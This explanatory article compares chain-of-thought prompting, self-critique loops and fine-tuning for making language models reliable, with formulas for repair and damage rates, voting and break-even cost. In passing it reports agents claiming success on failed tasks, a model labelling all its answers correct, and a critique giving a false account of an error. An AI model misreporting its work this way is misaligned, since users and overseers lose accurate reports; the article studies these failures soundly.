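# Self-critique, chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning compared as ways to make language models more reliable

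## The three methods and what counts as reliability

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use such models to answer questions, write programs and operate other software, and the models' mistakes read as fluently as their correct answers. Developers who want fewer mistakes have three broad options. In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the developer uses instructions or examples to get the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. In a *self-critique loop*, the model answers, assesses its own answer and revises it, once or several times. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers (usually billions of them) that the network uses to compute each token.

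Chain-of-thought prompting and self-critique don't change the model's weights but use extra computation on every question, whereas fine-tuning does most of its computation beforehand, in a training run. Which method is best depends heavily on the baseline, because a method that does better than one plain answer can still do worse than several plain answers produced with the same amount of computation. It also depends on what one wants from a reliable system, since a model with a high average score can still behave very badly in some cases.

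One school arithmetic problem is enough to show how each method works. It comes from GSM8K, a widely used test set of grade-school word problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an attempt at it by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period. Christina has invited 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't turn up. Bags cost $2 each, so she needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags and will spend $24. GPT-3.5 adjusted for the absent friends twice. It subtracted them first, which left 12 guests, and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave nine bags and a total of $18.

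### Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting puts worked examples before the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) built each example from a question, the reasoning steps and the answer, and wrote eight by hand for most of their arithmetic tests. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the solved example showed only the answer, the model produced the wrong total, 27. When the example also showed the steps, the model produced 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct total.

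Chain-of-thought prompting works partly because a language model computes each token from all the text before it, including the text it has just written. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step. It also generates more tokens, and so does more computation, than if it answered straight away, especially on problems with more steps.

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting needs no examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin. They called the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to produce the answer. The second call receives the question and the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a small program extracts the first number that follows. The same sentence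 can be used for every task, whereas few-shot prompting needs someone to write examples for each type of question. Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy drops when the examples are of a different type from the question.

Christina's $18 was already a chain-of-thought answer. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to explain its reasoning, and the model did so in several steps, one of which was wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't include a check of earlier steps, so the error carries through the rest of the answer.

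A natural remedy is to ask again. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed *self-consistency*, which samples several chains of thought for the same question and returns the most common final answer. Ordinary "greedy" decoding always takes the most probable next token and therefore yields a single chain. Self-consistency picks tokens partly at random, so that the chains differ. If the m chains end in answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns

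answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where the term 1(aᵢ = a) counts 1 when chain i ended in a and 0 otherwise. In words, it throws the reasoning away and counts votes. Suppose five chains about the gift bags end in 24, 18, 24, 24 and 12 (an invented tally). The method returns 24.

Wang and colleagues base voting on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. This is plausible for arithmetic slips but unlikely to hold for misreadings that a question's wording invites. If three of the five chains apply Christina's discount twice, the vote returns 18. Voting also requires answers that can be compared, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For an essay or a summary, someone would first have to define what it means for two outputs to agree.

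### Self-critique loops

Where self-consistency makes fresh attempts that know nothing of each other, a self-critique loop feeds the model its own earlier answer. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, give what has become the standard version, with one model in every role:

1. Answer. The model receives the question and writes a first answer, y₀.
2. Critique. The same model receives the question and the current answer yₜ, with a prompt that asks for feedback, and writes a critique fₜ.
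3. Stop or continue. If the critique contains an agreed stop signal, or the loop has reached its limit, the procedure returns yₜ.
4. Revise. The model receives the question together with all earlier answers and critiques, writes yₜ₊₁, and the loop goes back to step 2.

Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. They put sample critiques in the prompt to make the feedback specific (it points to a phrase or line) and actionable (it proposes a change). In their coding example, the first answer adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. In its critique, the model identifies the loop as the slow part and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it then uses in the revision.

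Huang and colleagues ran a three-call version of this loop on the gift bags. After GPT-3.5 answered $18, they told it to review its answer for problems, and then to improve the answer based on the problems it had found. The final answer, $24, was correct, but the critique was wrong. GPT-3.5 wrote that it had been a mistake to use 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is the figure the question gives. The real mistake was to shrink the guest list first. The recalculation in the critique happened to apply the 0.75 factor only once, and the last call repeated that recalculation almost word for word.

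The instruction to find problems also implies that there are some. Another math question asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated $75, but when told to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake here too. Huang and colleagues present this as a failed self-correction. For some other models, they used a more neutral prompt, which allows that the answer may be correct.

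Self-Refine edits a draft, while *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) proposed starting again. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a reflection prompt turns a failing score into a short note on what went wrong. The note goes into a memory, which usually holds one to three notes, and the actor tries again from the beginning with the notes in its prompt. For Christina's party, a useful note would be that the 0.75 rate already accounts for the absent guests.

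Shinn and colleagues meant Reflexion mainly for *agents*, language models that use tools to act in several steps, with each result shaping the next step. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that still uses this design. Its memory holds at most three notes, and once the memory is full, a new note replaces the oldest. A retry assumes that the environment can return to its starting state, which is impossible if, for example, the agent has already sent a payment. In the simulated households where Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion, the software reset the environment after each failure.

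Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, changed the critique step by having the model use a tool before it writes its critique. For a factual question, the model writes a search query and receives a snippet from a web page. For a mathematical one, it writes a program, and an interpreter returns the result or an error message. The model then revises its answer based on what came back. On factual questions, Gou and colleagues allowed three rounds of correction and stopped early if the answer stayed the same twice in a row. An interpreter would catch any slip in multiplying 9 by 2, but it would not by itself catch the doubled discount, because a program that computes 16 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 2 runs without error and prints 18.

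These methods differ most in where the information in the critique comes from. Huang and colleagues use the term *intrinsic self-correction* for a loop in which the model gets no outside help from tools, tests, retrieved text, other models or correct answers. *External feedback* is a signal from outside the model, such as a failed test or a retrieved document. Standard Self-Refine is intrinsic, while CRITIC is designed to use external feedback.

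Reflexion's feedback can be external or come from the model itself, depending on the evaluator, and this has caused much confusion. In the question-answering experiments of Shinn and colleagues, the evaluator compared each attempt with the correct answer. In the household tasks, it was either a language model or a simple rule that called for reflection when the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or had taken more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests and an interpreter ran them, so the test results were external even though the model chose what to test. Huang and colleagues object to using correct answers because anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model. That seems right for arithmetic, but the objection has less force in software work, where a test suite often exists before the code does.

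*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of self-correction research, reports success where reliable external feedback is available, but no successful case on general tasks where the feedback came only from a prompted model.

An intrinsic loop can also fail at the step that decides when to stop. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran Reflexion on a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters and had the model assess its own answers. The model labelled every answer "correct" on two mathematics benchmarks, so it never retried, and the method became a single chain of thought with no outward sign of the change.

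### Fine-tuning

Prompting can correct Christina's answer, but the model will be just as likely to make the same mistake next time, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change that tendency.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate examples. One example might pair the gift-bag question x with a worked solution y that ends in 24. The training software measures how improbable the model finds that solution, token by token:

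L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here θ stands for the weights, and p_θ is the model's probability for the next token of the example, given the question and the example so far. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total, mostly by raising the probability of tokens that the model would not have written. The loss measures how closely the model matches the example and has no term for whether an answer is correct, so a wrong worked solution would teach just as effectively as a right one.

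Fine-tuning data are pairs of inputs and good outputs, and the inputs need to resemble those the model will meet in use. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, an undated guide for developers, suggests starting with 50 or more examples and putting quality before quantity. Its worked example, correcting errors in Icelandic sentences, uses 1,000. More ambitious behaviour takes more data. To train agents to recover when a tool fails, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built over 50,000 records of tool use in which something goes wrong and the agent then fixes it, with GPT-5 writing the repairs. They also added a second loss term that counts the tokens of the corrective steps again, so that those steps weigh more in training.

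Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), the technique that Vuddanti and colleagues used, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction alongside them. LoRA replaces a d × d weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × k, A is k × d, and k is small. Training changes only A and B. For d = 4,096 and k = 8, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 16.8 million to 65,536, about 0.4 percent of the original number. The correction BA has rank at most k, so it can shift the layer's behaviour in only a few independent directions. LoRA specifies how the update is stored and computed, and it works with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

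*Reinforcement learning* replaces the worked solution with a score. The model samples its own solutions to the gift-bag problem, a program compares each final number with 24, and training raises the probability of the solutions that scored well. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual objective as

maximise over θ: E[ R(y, y\*) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ].

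R is the reward from the checker, which compares the sampled response y with the known correct one y\*. The second term measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training, π_θ, have drifted from those of a fixed reference model, π_ref, and β sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The penalty makes the model less likely to stop producing ordinary language as training increases its reward.

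This kind of reinforcement learning needs training problems whose answers a program can check, so it suits mathematics and code much better than, say, legal advice. Nobody has to write out the reasoning steps, which Wei and colleagues identify as the expensive part of training on reasoning. However, a reward based only on the final number doesn't depend on how the model reached it. GPT-3.5's revised answer would have earned full marks despite its false account of what had gone wrong.

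### Where the boundaries blur

The three methods were easy to tell apart in 2022, when users prompted for a chain of thought from models that would otherwise answer at once. Most leading models today are *reasoning models*, which have been trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being asked. In it, the model often recomputes an earlier step or abandons an approach. A user who sends Christina's problem to a reasoning model gets step-by-step work and some self-checking from a single call, and both come from fine-tuning.

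Kumar and colleagues show how developers can train a model to check and correct its own answers. The model attempts a problem, is told that its solution might contain an error, and tries again. Training maximizes the total reward across both attempts. The checker that scores the answers is used only during training, so the model has no outside signal in use. By the definition above, this is still intrinsic self-correction, although the weights have been trained for it.

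They chose reinforcement learning because training a model to imitate good corrections had two problems. The examples in a fixed collection contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, and a model that has learned to fix those mistakes does not necessarily fix its own. The model can also learn the easier strategy of giving its best possible answer first and then barely changing it.

PALADIN fine-tunes its agents on failures. When a tool breaks during use, the agents also look up the most similar case in a bank of about 55 failures and follow the remedy stored with it.

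If a researcher adds "Let's think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt and sees no improvement, the result is little evidence about the value of intermediate steps, since the model was going to write them anyway. Comparing a reasoning model with the same model before its reasoning training changes both the weights and the number of tokens per answer, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

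### What counts as reliable

Most of the literature reports accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly. Reliability requires more than accuracy, starting with the same answer on repeated runs. Suppose two systems both score 80 percent. A steady system gets the same 80 percent of questions right every time, while an erratic one gets each question right four times in five, at random. Over five runs, the steady system is right all five times on 80 percent of the questions and the erratic one on about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Self-consistency would help the erratic system but not the steady one. OpenAI makes a related distinction between the accuracy of responses and the consistency of behaviour. It recommends better context (supplying missing or newer facts) for accuracy and work on the model itself, including fine-tuning, for consistency. Consistency alone is not enough, because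 a model that answers $18 on every run is perfectly consistent even if $18 is wrong.

A reliable system also makes few confident errors. GPT-3.5 gave $18 in the same tone as $24, so a reader who did not redo the sum had no warning. Ideally a system would be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found evidence that models fell short of this when they tested ways of counting votes. Weighting each chain by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length, gave almost the same accuracy as plain counting, because the probabilities were so close together. The models could not distinguish well between their correct and incorrect solutions. Those models are now old, but any intrinsic critique depends on a model's ability to make this distinction.

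An agent's typical confident error is to report success after it has failed. Vuddanti and colleagues measure this with the catastrophic success rate, defined as 1 − (hallucinated successes ÷ total failures), where a hallucinated success is a task the agent reports as done although it isn't. Despite the name, a higher rate is better.

Reliability also includes recovery after a mistake. For tool failures, Vuddanti and colleagues define a recovery rate, which is the number of failures the agent recovered from divided by the number it encountered. They compute their measures on simulated tools with GPT-5 as the grader, so any grading errors GPT-5 makes affect the figures.

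Two rates describe how self-critique changes answers to questions with a right answer. The *repair rate* r is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the *damage rate* d is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Publications often give both as shares of all problems, which makes the damage look smaller. For example, Kumar and colleagues report that a Gemini model, before they trained it, solved 52.6 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems at the first attempt. On the second attempt, it corrected its answers to 4.6 percent of all problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8 percent. Dividing by the shares that were initially wrong and initially right gives r = 4.6/47.4, about 10 percent, and d = 15.8/52.6, about 30 percent.

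The importance of each of these properties depends on the consequences of a failure. OpenAI contrasts marketing copy that an editor has to fix with a customer who receives a refund of $1,000 instead of $100.

### The four criteria

*Accuracy* is the first criterion, since the others matter little if the answers are wrong. A method's accuracy is informative only when compared with that of the alternatives the developer could have used on the same model.

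*Cost* has several components. Mirzaei counts every token the model generates for a question, including critiques and reflections the user never sees. This is a fair basis for comparing prompting methods, but it leaves out some of a deployer's costs. A revision loop sends the earlier drafts back to the model as input each time, and its steps must run in sequence, whereas the samples for a vote can run in parallel. Fine-tuning adds the price of data and training, but OpenAI notes that it can shorten prompts afterwards because the model no longer needs the instructions and examples. The call counts below for Self-Refine and Reflexion are Mirzaei's, for up to three rounds.

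| Method | Model calls per question | Basis for changing or choosing an answer | Material needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot chain of thought | 1 | None | A few worked examples per task |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 2 in the original form | None | One sentence |
| Self-consistency | 1 per sample | Agreement among samples | A chain-of-thought prompt |
| Self-Refine | 7 | The model's own critique | Sample critiques |
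| Reflexion | 1 to 10 | An evaluator's verdict and written notes | An evaluator |
| CRITIC | Varies with rounds and tool use | Search results or program output | Tools and examples of their use |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 after training | None at the time of use | From about 50 to tens of thousands of examples |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 after training | None at the time of use | Problems with checkable answers |

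*Transparency* is how far a person can see why the system gave a particular output. Chain-of-thought prompting is appealing here because the model writes out its steps. Anyone who reads GPT-3.5's first attempt can find the line where the guest list shrinks to 12. Wei and colleagues call the chain an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but add that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remains an open question. Their caution was wise, since written reasoning can mislead. A reader who trusted the gift-bag critique, for example, would misunderstand what had gone wrong. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights without producing any text that explains the change.

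*Auditability* is how far a third party can later reconstruct and check what the system did and which version did it. It depends largely on record-keeping, and a system can have either auditability or transparency without the other. An auditor can't use a clear chain of thought that nobody saved. If a fine-tuned model's weights and training data are archived, an auditor can rerun the exact version in question, even if nobody can explain why those weights produce 24.

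The prompting methods require detailed records. To reconstruct how the model reached $24 in the Christina problem, an auditor would need all three prompts and responses, the sampling settings and the exact model version. This is why Huang and colleagues give dated model names where they exist and the date of access where they don't. For self-consistency, the record should also include the reasoning chains that lost the vote. When a model uses tools, its answers also depend on outside sources. Gou and colleagues stored every search query with its results because Google may return different ones later.

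## Formal conditions under which each method helps

Simple arithmetic can show when each method is able to raise accuracy. For self-critique, this requires only the initial accuracy p, the repair rate r and the damage rate d.

### One round of revision

Suppose a model answers N questions, gets a share p of them right, and then revises every answer. It starts with pN right answers and spoils a share d of them. It also starts with (1 − p)N wrong answers and repairs a share r of them. The change in accuracy is

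Δ = (1 − p)r − pd.

Revision gains when (1 − p)r > pd. Adding pr to both sides turns this into r > p(r + d), or

p < r/(r + d).

If the initial accuracy is above r/(r + d), revision lowers accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the formula for Δ an exact accounting identity rather than an empirical model. It holds for any set of questions, provided the same rule grades the answers before and after revision. The choice of rule affects r and d. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counts an answer as wrong if the grading software can't extract it, so a revision that makes a right answer unreadable to the software adds to d.

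Results for the same model can differ widely between tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the transitions for Mistral Large on several tasks. These include Boolean satisfiability, where the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true, and the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

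| Mistral Large | Satisfiability | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 32.5% | 8.5% |
| Right, then wrong | 2.1% | 9.75% |
| Right both times | 32.5% | 18.0% |
| Wrong both times | 32.9% | 63.75% |
| Initial accuracy p | 0.346 | 0.278 |
| Repair rate r | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Damage rate d | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Threshold r/(r + d) | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Change in accuracy Δ | +30.4 points | −1.25 points |

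On satisfiability, r is 32.5/(32.5 + 32.9), and d is 2.1/(2.1 + 32.5). The model started far below the threshold of 0.89, so it had a lot to gain. Checking a proposed solution to a satisfiability formula is easy even when finding one is hard. Stav and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low damage, although they have only one benchmark of this kind.

On BBEH, the model changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by only 1.25 points because it had few right answers to begin with. The percentages are multiples of 0.25, which suggests 400 questions, with 34 answers corrected and 39 made wrong. A difference of five questions could easily be chance, but losing 39 right answers is a problem whatever the net result.

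The condition gets much harder to meet as models improve. To break even, r must be p/(1 − p) times as large as d, and Reitich notes that this multiplier rises from 3 at an accuracy of 75 percent to 19 at 95 percent. At 95 percent, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, rules out any gain even if revision repairs every error. Mistral Large's damage rate on satisfiability was 6.1 percent, so the same loop that gained 30 points would lower the accuracy of a model that was already right 95 percent of the time.

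Accuracy before and after revision doesn't determine r and d. Reitich shows this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after revision. The model may have spoiled eight answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all nine of its errors, so the repair rate r could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

The threshold also assumes that spoiling a right answer does as much harm as repairing a wrong one does good. Zhang weights damage by λ, which changes the threshold to r/(r + λd). If spoiling a right answer is ten times as bad as leaving an error in place, the threshold for Mistral Large on satisfiability drops from 0.89 to 0.45.

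A developer can also apply the condition to each question separately, with p as the probability that the answer is right. With the satisfiability rates, the system should revise any answer it considers less than 89 percent likely to be right. With the BBEH rates, that threshold falls to 25 percent. This requires the system's confidence to be calibrated, and r and d to be the same for doubtful and confident answers. The second assumption may not hold because, as Zhang points out, a model may be unsure of an answer and still get it wrong on the next pass.

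### Repeated rounds

If r and d stay the same from round to round, accuracy follows

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − d) + (1 − pₜ)r.

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and losses cancel out, which happens at p\* = r/(r + d). The value that separates gain from loss in one round is therefore also the value that repeated rounds approach. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the whole curve, which in the notation used here is

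pₜ = p\* − (1 − r − d)ᵗ (p\* − p₀).

As long as r + d is below 1, each round closes a share r + d of the remaining gap to the final accuracy. The initial accuracy p₀ affects the accuracy at each round but not the value it converges to. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B, a small open model, by planting right and wrong first answers so that initial accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Accuracy converged to the same value each time.

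Stav and colleagues measured a single revision, but the formula also gives the accuracy after further rounds if the rates stay constant. On satisfiability, Mistral Large would rise from 35 percent to 65, 78 and 84 percent over three rounds, and eventually to 89. On BBEH, it would fall towards 25 percent and level off there, even though each further round would still correct about 9 percent of all answers and spoil another 9 percent.

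If d, the rate at which revision turns right answers wrong, is zero, accuracy approaches 100 percent over repeated rounds for any repair rate above zero. d is zero when a checker with access to the correct answers stops the loop at the first right one, which is one reason such experiments show much better results than intrinsic self-correction.

Real rates aren't constant, partly because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers, of which five are slips that revision fixes 80 percent of the time and five are misreadings that it never fixes. In the first round, r, the share of wrong answers fixed, is 40 percent. That leaves one slip and five misreadings, so r falls to about 13 percent in the second round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues treat the average rates as constant and report that these rates barely changed over several rounds for Llama3-8B. This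 is a useful check, but the result may not hold for other models.

Models seem to differ in this respect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that correction levelled off at 20 percent after one round for DeepSeek, while GPT-3.5 reached 68 percent by the third round. Calculation mistakes made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's. The paper hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as setting up the problem wrongly, which are harder to fix by looking again. If that is right, r tends to fall as p rises, and both changes make self-critique less useful.

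The text the model sees also changes from round to round. The constant-rate formula assumes that only the latest answer goes back to the model, but Self-Refine sends all the earlier answers and critiques. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that open-ended answers improved quickly and then drifted, with more and more right answers turning wrong. We would expect some increase in losses even at a constant d, since there are more right answers to lose. But with constant rates and r + d below 1, accuracy can't rise and then fall, so a curve that does both is evidence that the rates have changed. A net loss alone isn't, because a model that starts above r/(r + d) loses accuracy at constant rates too. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that self-correction largely broke more than it fixed over the iterations when models checked their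 own answers, but this doesn't by itself show that the rates changed.

Even in a single round, r and d depend on the instruction, the context and the mix of questions. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same initial answers to yes-or-no reading questions from BoolQ. More forceful instructions to switch answers increased the losses more than the repairs. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included a helper text from another model, it broke 100. For arithmetic problems, Reitich estimated the rates on an even mix of five difficulty levels and then predicted accuracy on one level at a time. The average error was 7.1 points, compared with 0.8 points on the original mix. Anyone using these rates to decide whether to deploy a loop should therefore measure them with the actual prompt and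 on the kind of questions the system will get.

### Sampling and selection

Sampling several answers never overwrites a right answer, but the system still has to choose one of them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split its accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = coverage × P(the chosen answer is right, given that at least one is).

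More samples can raise coverage, while a better selection rule, such as running tests on candidate programs, raises the second factor.

Suppose each sampled answer is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Three samples include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. A majority vote is right if at least two of the three are:

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343 = 0.784.

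With coverage of 97.3 percent, voting reaches an accuracy of 78.4 percent, so its chance of choosing a right answer when one is available is 0.784/0.973, or about 0.81. Two votes would achieve nothing, because they either agree or tie. If a tie goes to the earlier answer, as in the protocol of Yang, Li and colleagues, the result is always the first answer.

The figure of 0.784 also assumes that two wrong answers always agree, as they would on a yes-or-no question. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) points out that in practice self-consistency votes over many possible answers. If wrong answers never matched, one right answer and two wrong ones would produce a three-way tie. Choosing the earliest answer would then be right a third of the time, which would raise accuracy to 0.847.

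The size of the majority also indicates how likely the answer is to be right. In the yes-or-no case, a unanimous vote is right about 93 percent of the time, but a vote of two to one is right only 70 percent of the time (0.441 out of 0.630), no better than a single answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent when the split is eight to six. Users therefore learn more from a system that reports the split than from one that reports only the winner.

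The independence assumption is doubtful because samples from one model share the same training and prompt. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the model has a 0.9 probability of answering correctly on each of three quarters of the questions and a 0.1 probability on each of the rest. Its average accuracy is still 0.7. Taking three votes raises accuracy to 97.2 percent on the easy questions and lowers it to 2.8 percent on the hard ones. Overall accuracy is then 73.6 percent, compared with 78.4 percent if errors were independent. As votes are added, accuracy approaches but never exceeds 75 percent. Coverage approaches 100 percent, since even the hard questions occasionally get a right answer, so the remaining errors come from failing to select it.

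*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version: with unlimited votes, the error rate equals the share of cases in which shared causes push the voters' accuracy below one half. The paper also gives an effective number of independent votes for n votes with correlation γ between them:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)γ).

At a correlation of 0.1, the share of right votes among a thousand varies about as much as it would among ten independent votes. This isn't a direct measure of accuracy. If the shared causes never push accuracy below one half, voting still converges to the right answer, but more slowly. Using several different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because language models often err on the same cases, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes how few independent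 votes a panel of models can amount to.

Self-critique also has to be compared with voting, because a loop of answer, critique and revision takes three calls, the same as three votes. At an initial accuracy of 0.7 with independent errors, the loop has to gain 8.4 points to match voting. To do so, it must correct 28 percent of wrong answers if it spoils no correct ones, and 42 percent if it spoils 6 percent of correct ones. In the example with easy and hard questions, the loop has to gain only 3.6 points. Self-critique is therefore most likely to match or beat voting where a model's errors are consistent but the model can still recognise them on review.

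### Serial computation and chain of thought

The formal case for chain-of-thought prompting concerns what a model can compute, regardless of its error rates. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel but needs the previous layer's output. In one forward pass, which produces a single token, the model can therefore perform only a limited number of sequential steps, however long the question is.

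*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that a transformer's depth limits the number of serial computations it can do without a chain of thought, while writing T steps allows it to do T of them. For example, a model may have to track a ball under one of five cups through a list of n swaps. With a chain of thought, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, and each new position depends only on the last one and the next swap. Without written steps, it has to work through the entire list within its fixed number of layers.

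The theorems compare transformers with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results, which depend on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n. All rows below assume numbers with about log n bits of precision.

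| Written steps | Problems the transformer can decide | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax |
| About log n | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax |
| About n | Only problems solvable in time n² | Averaging |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Averaging |

Attention lets one position draw on others. Softmax attention, which real models use, spreads its weight over all available positions. Averaging attention is an idealised version that puts equal weight on the highest-scoring positions and none on the rest.

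So a few written steps are not enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a linear number of steps is enough to recognise all regular languages, including the cup problem. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can follow.

These results come with several assumptions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the input grows. A problem with only a few steps may fit into a single pass.
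- Precision grows slowly with the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a constant number of bits makes transformers weaker, even with about log n written steps, while unlimited precision makes them much stronger but is unrealistic.
- TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. Researchers widely believe this but have not proved it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) bases the advantage of written steps on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that includes all regular languages.
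- Suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* warns that its positive results don't imply that training will find them.

Christina's gift bag problem takes only a few steps, so the theorems don't explain why written steps help with problems like it. They are more relevant to long calculations, and they show a limit of voting. *Let Me Think!* (2025) discusses the problem of deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected, which transformers of fixed depth probably can't solve directly. If every sample is too short for the necessary computation, samples reach the right answer only by luck, and voting among them helps little. According to the paper's subtitle, one long chain can be worth "exponentially many" short ones.

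A model that can compute serially can still be unreliable. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Long chains therefore need very accurate steps or a way to correct errors.

### Fine-tuning and the break-even point

Fine-tuning can change p, r and d, and it need not change them together. Training on good first answers aims at p. Training on wrong answers paired with corrections aims at r, and training on right answers that the model should leave alone aims at d. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* reports that large-scale fine-tuning does enable self-correction. An invented example shows why it matters which of the three changes:

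| | p | r | d | Accuracy after revision | Change from revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 62.0% | +2.0 points |
| Better first answers | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 76.0% | −4.0 points |
| More repairs | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 70.0% | +10.0 points |
| Less damage | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 66.8% | +6.8 points |

Better first answers give the highest accuracy here, but they also raise p above the threshold of 0.67, so the revision loop that used to help now lowers accuracy. The developer should drop the loop to keep accuracy at 80 percent. In practice, r and d will probably change as p rises, so a developer who fine-tunes a model should measure both again before keeping an existing loop.

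Training also has to pay for itself. Let F be the fixed cost of data, training and testing, c₀ the cost of a query with the current method, and c₁ the cost of a query with the fine-tuned model. After N queries, the current method has cost c₀N and fine-tuning has cost F + c₁N. The two are equal at

N = F/(c₀ − c₁),

the fixed cost divided by the saving per query. Suppose, with invented prices, that fine-tuning costs $6,000 and replaces a five-sample vote at 1 cent per query with a single call at 0.4 cents. The saving is 0.6 cents, so fine-tuning breaks even after a million queries. At 20,000 queries a day, that takes 50 days. If the fine-tuned model costs as much per query as the method it replaces, it never breaks even on cost alone.

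This calculation assumes equal accuracy. If fine-tuning also raises accuracy by one percentage point and each error costs the deployer 50 cents, it saves another 0.5 cents per query, and the break-even point falls to about 545,000 queries. A loss of accuracy raises the break-even point. The deployer also pays the fixed cost again whenever it moves to a new base model and has to retrain, so fine-tuning saves money only if the model handles more queries than the break-even point before it is replaced.

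## Experiments that add or remove a request for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting became standard because of results from 2022, on models that developers have long since replaced. When Wei and colleagues added reasoning steps to the solved examples in the prompt, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9 to 56.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

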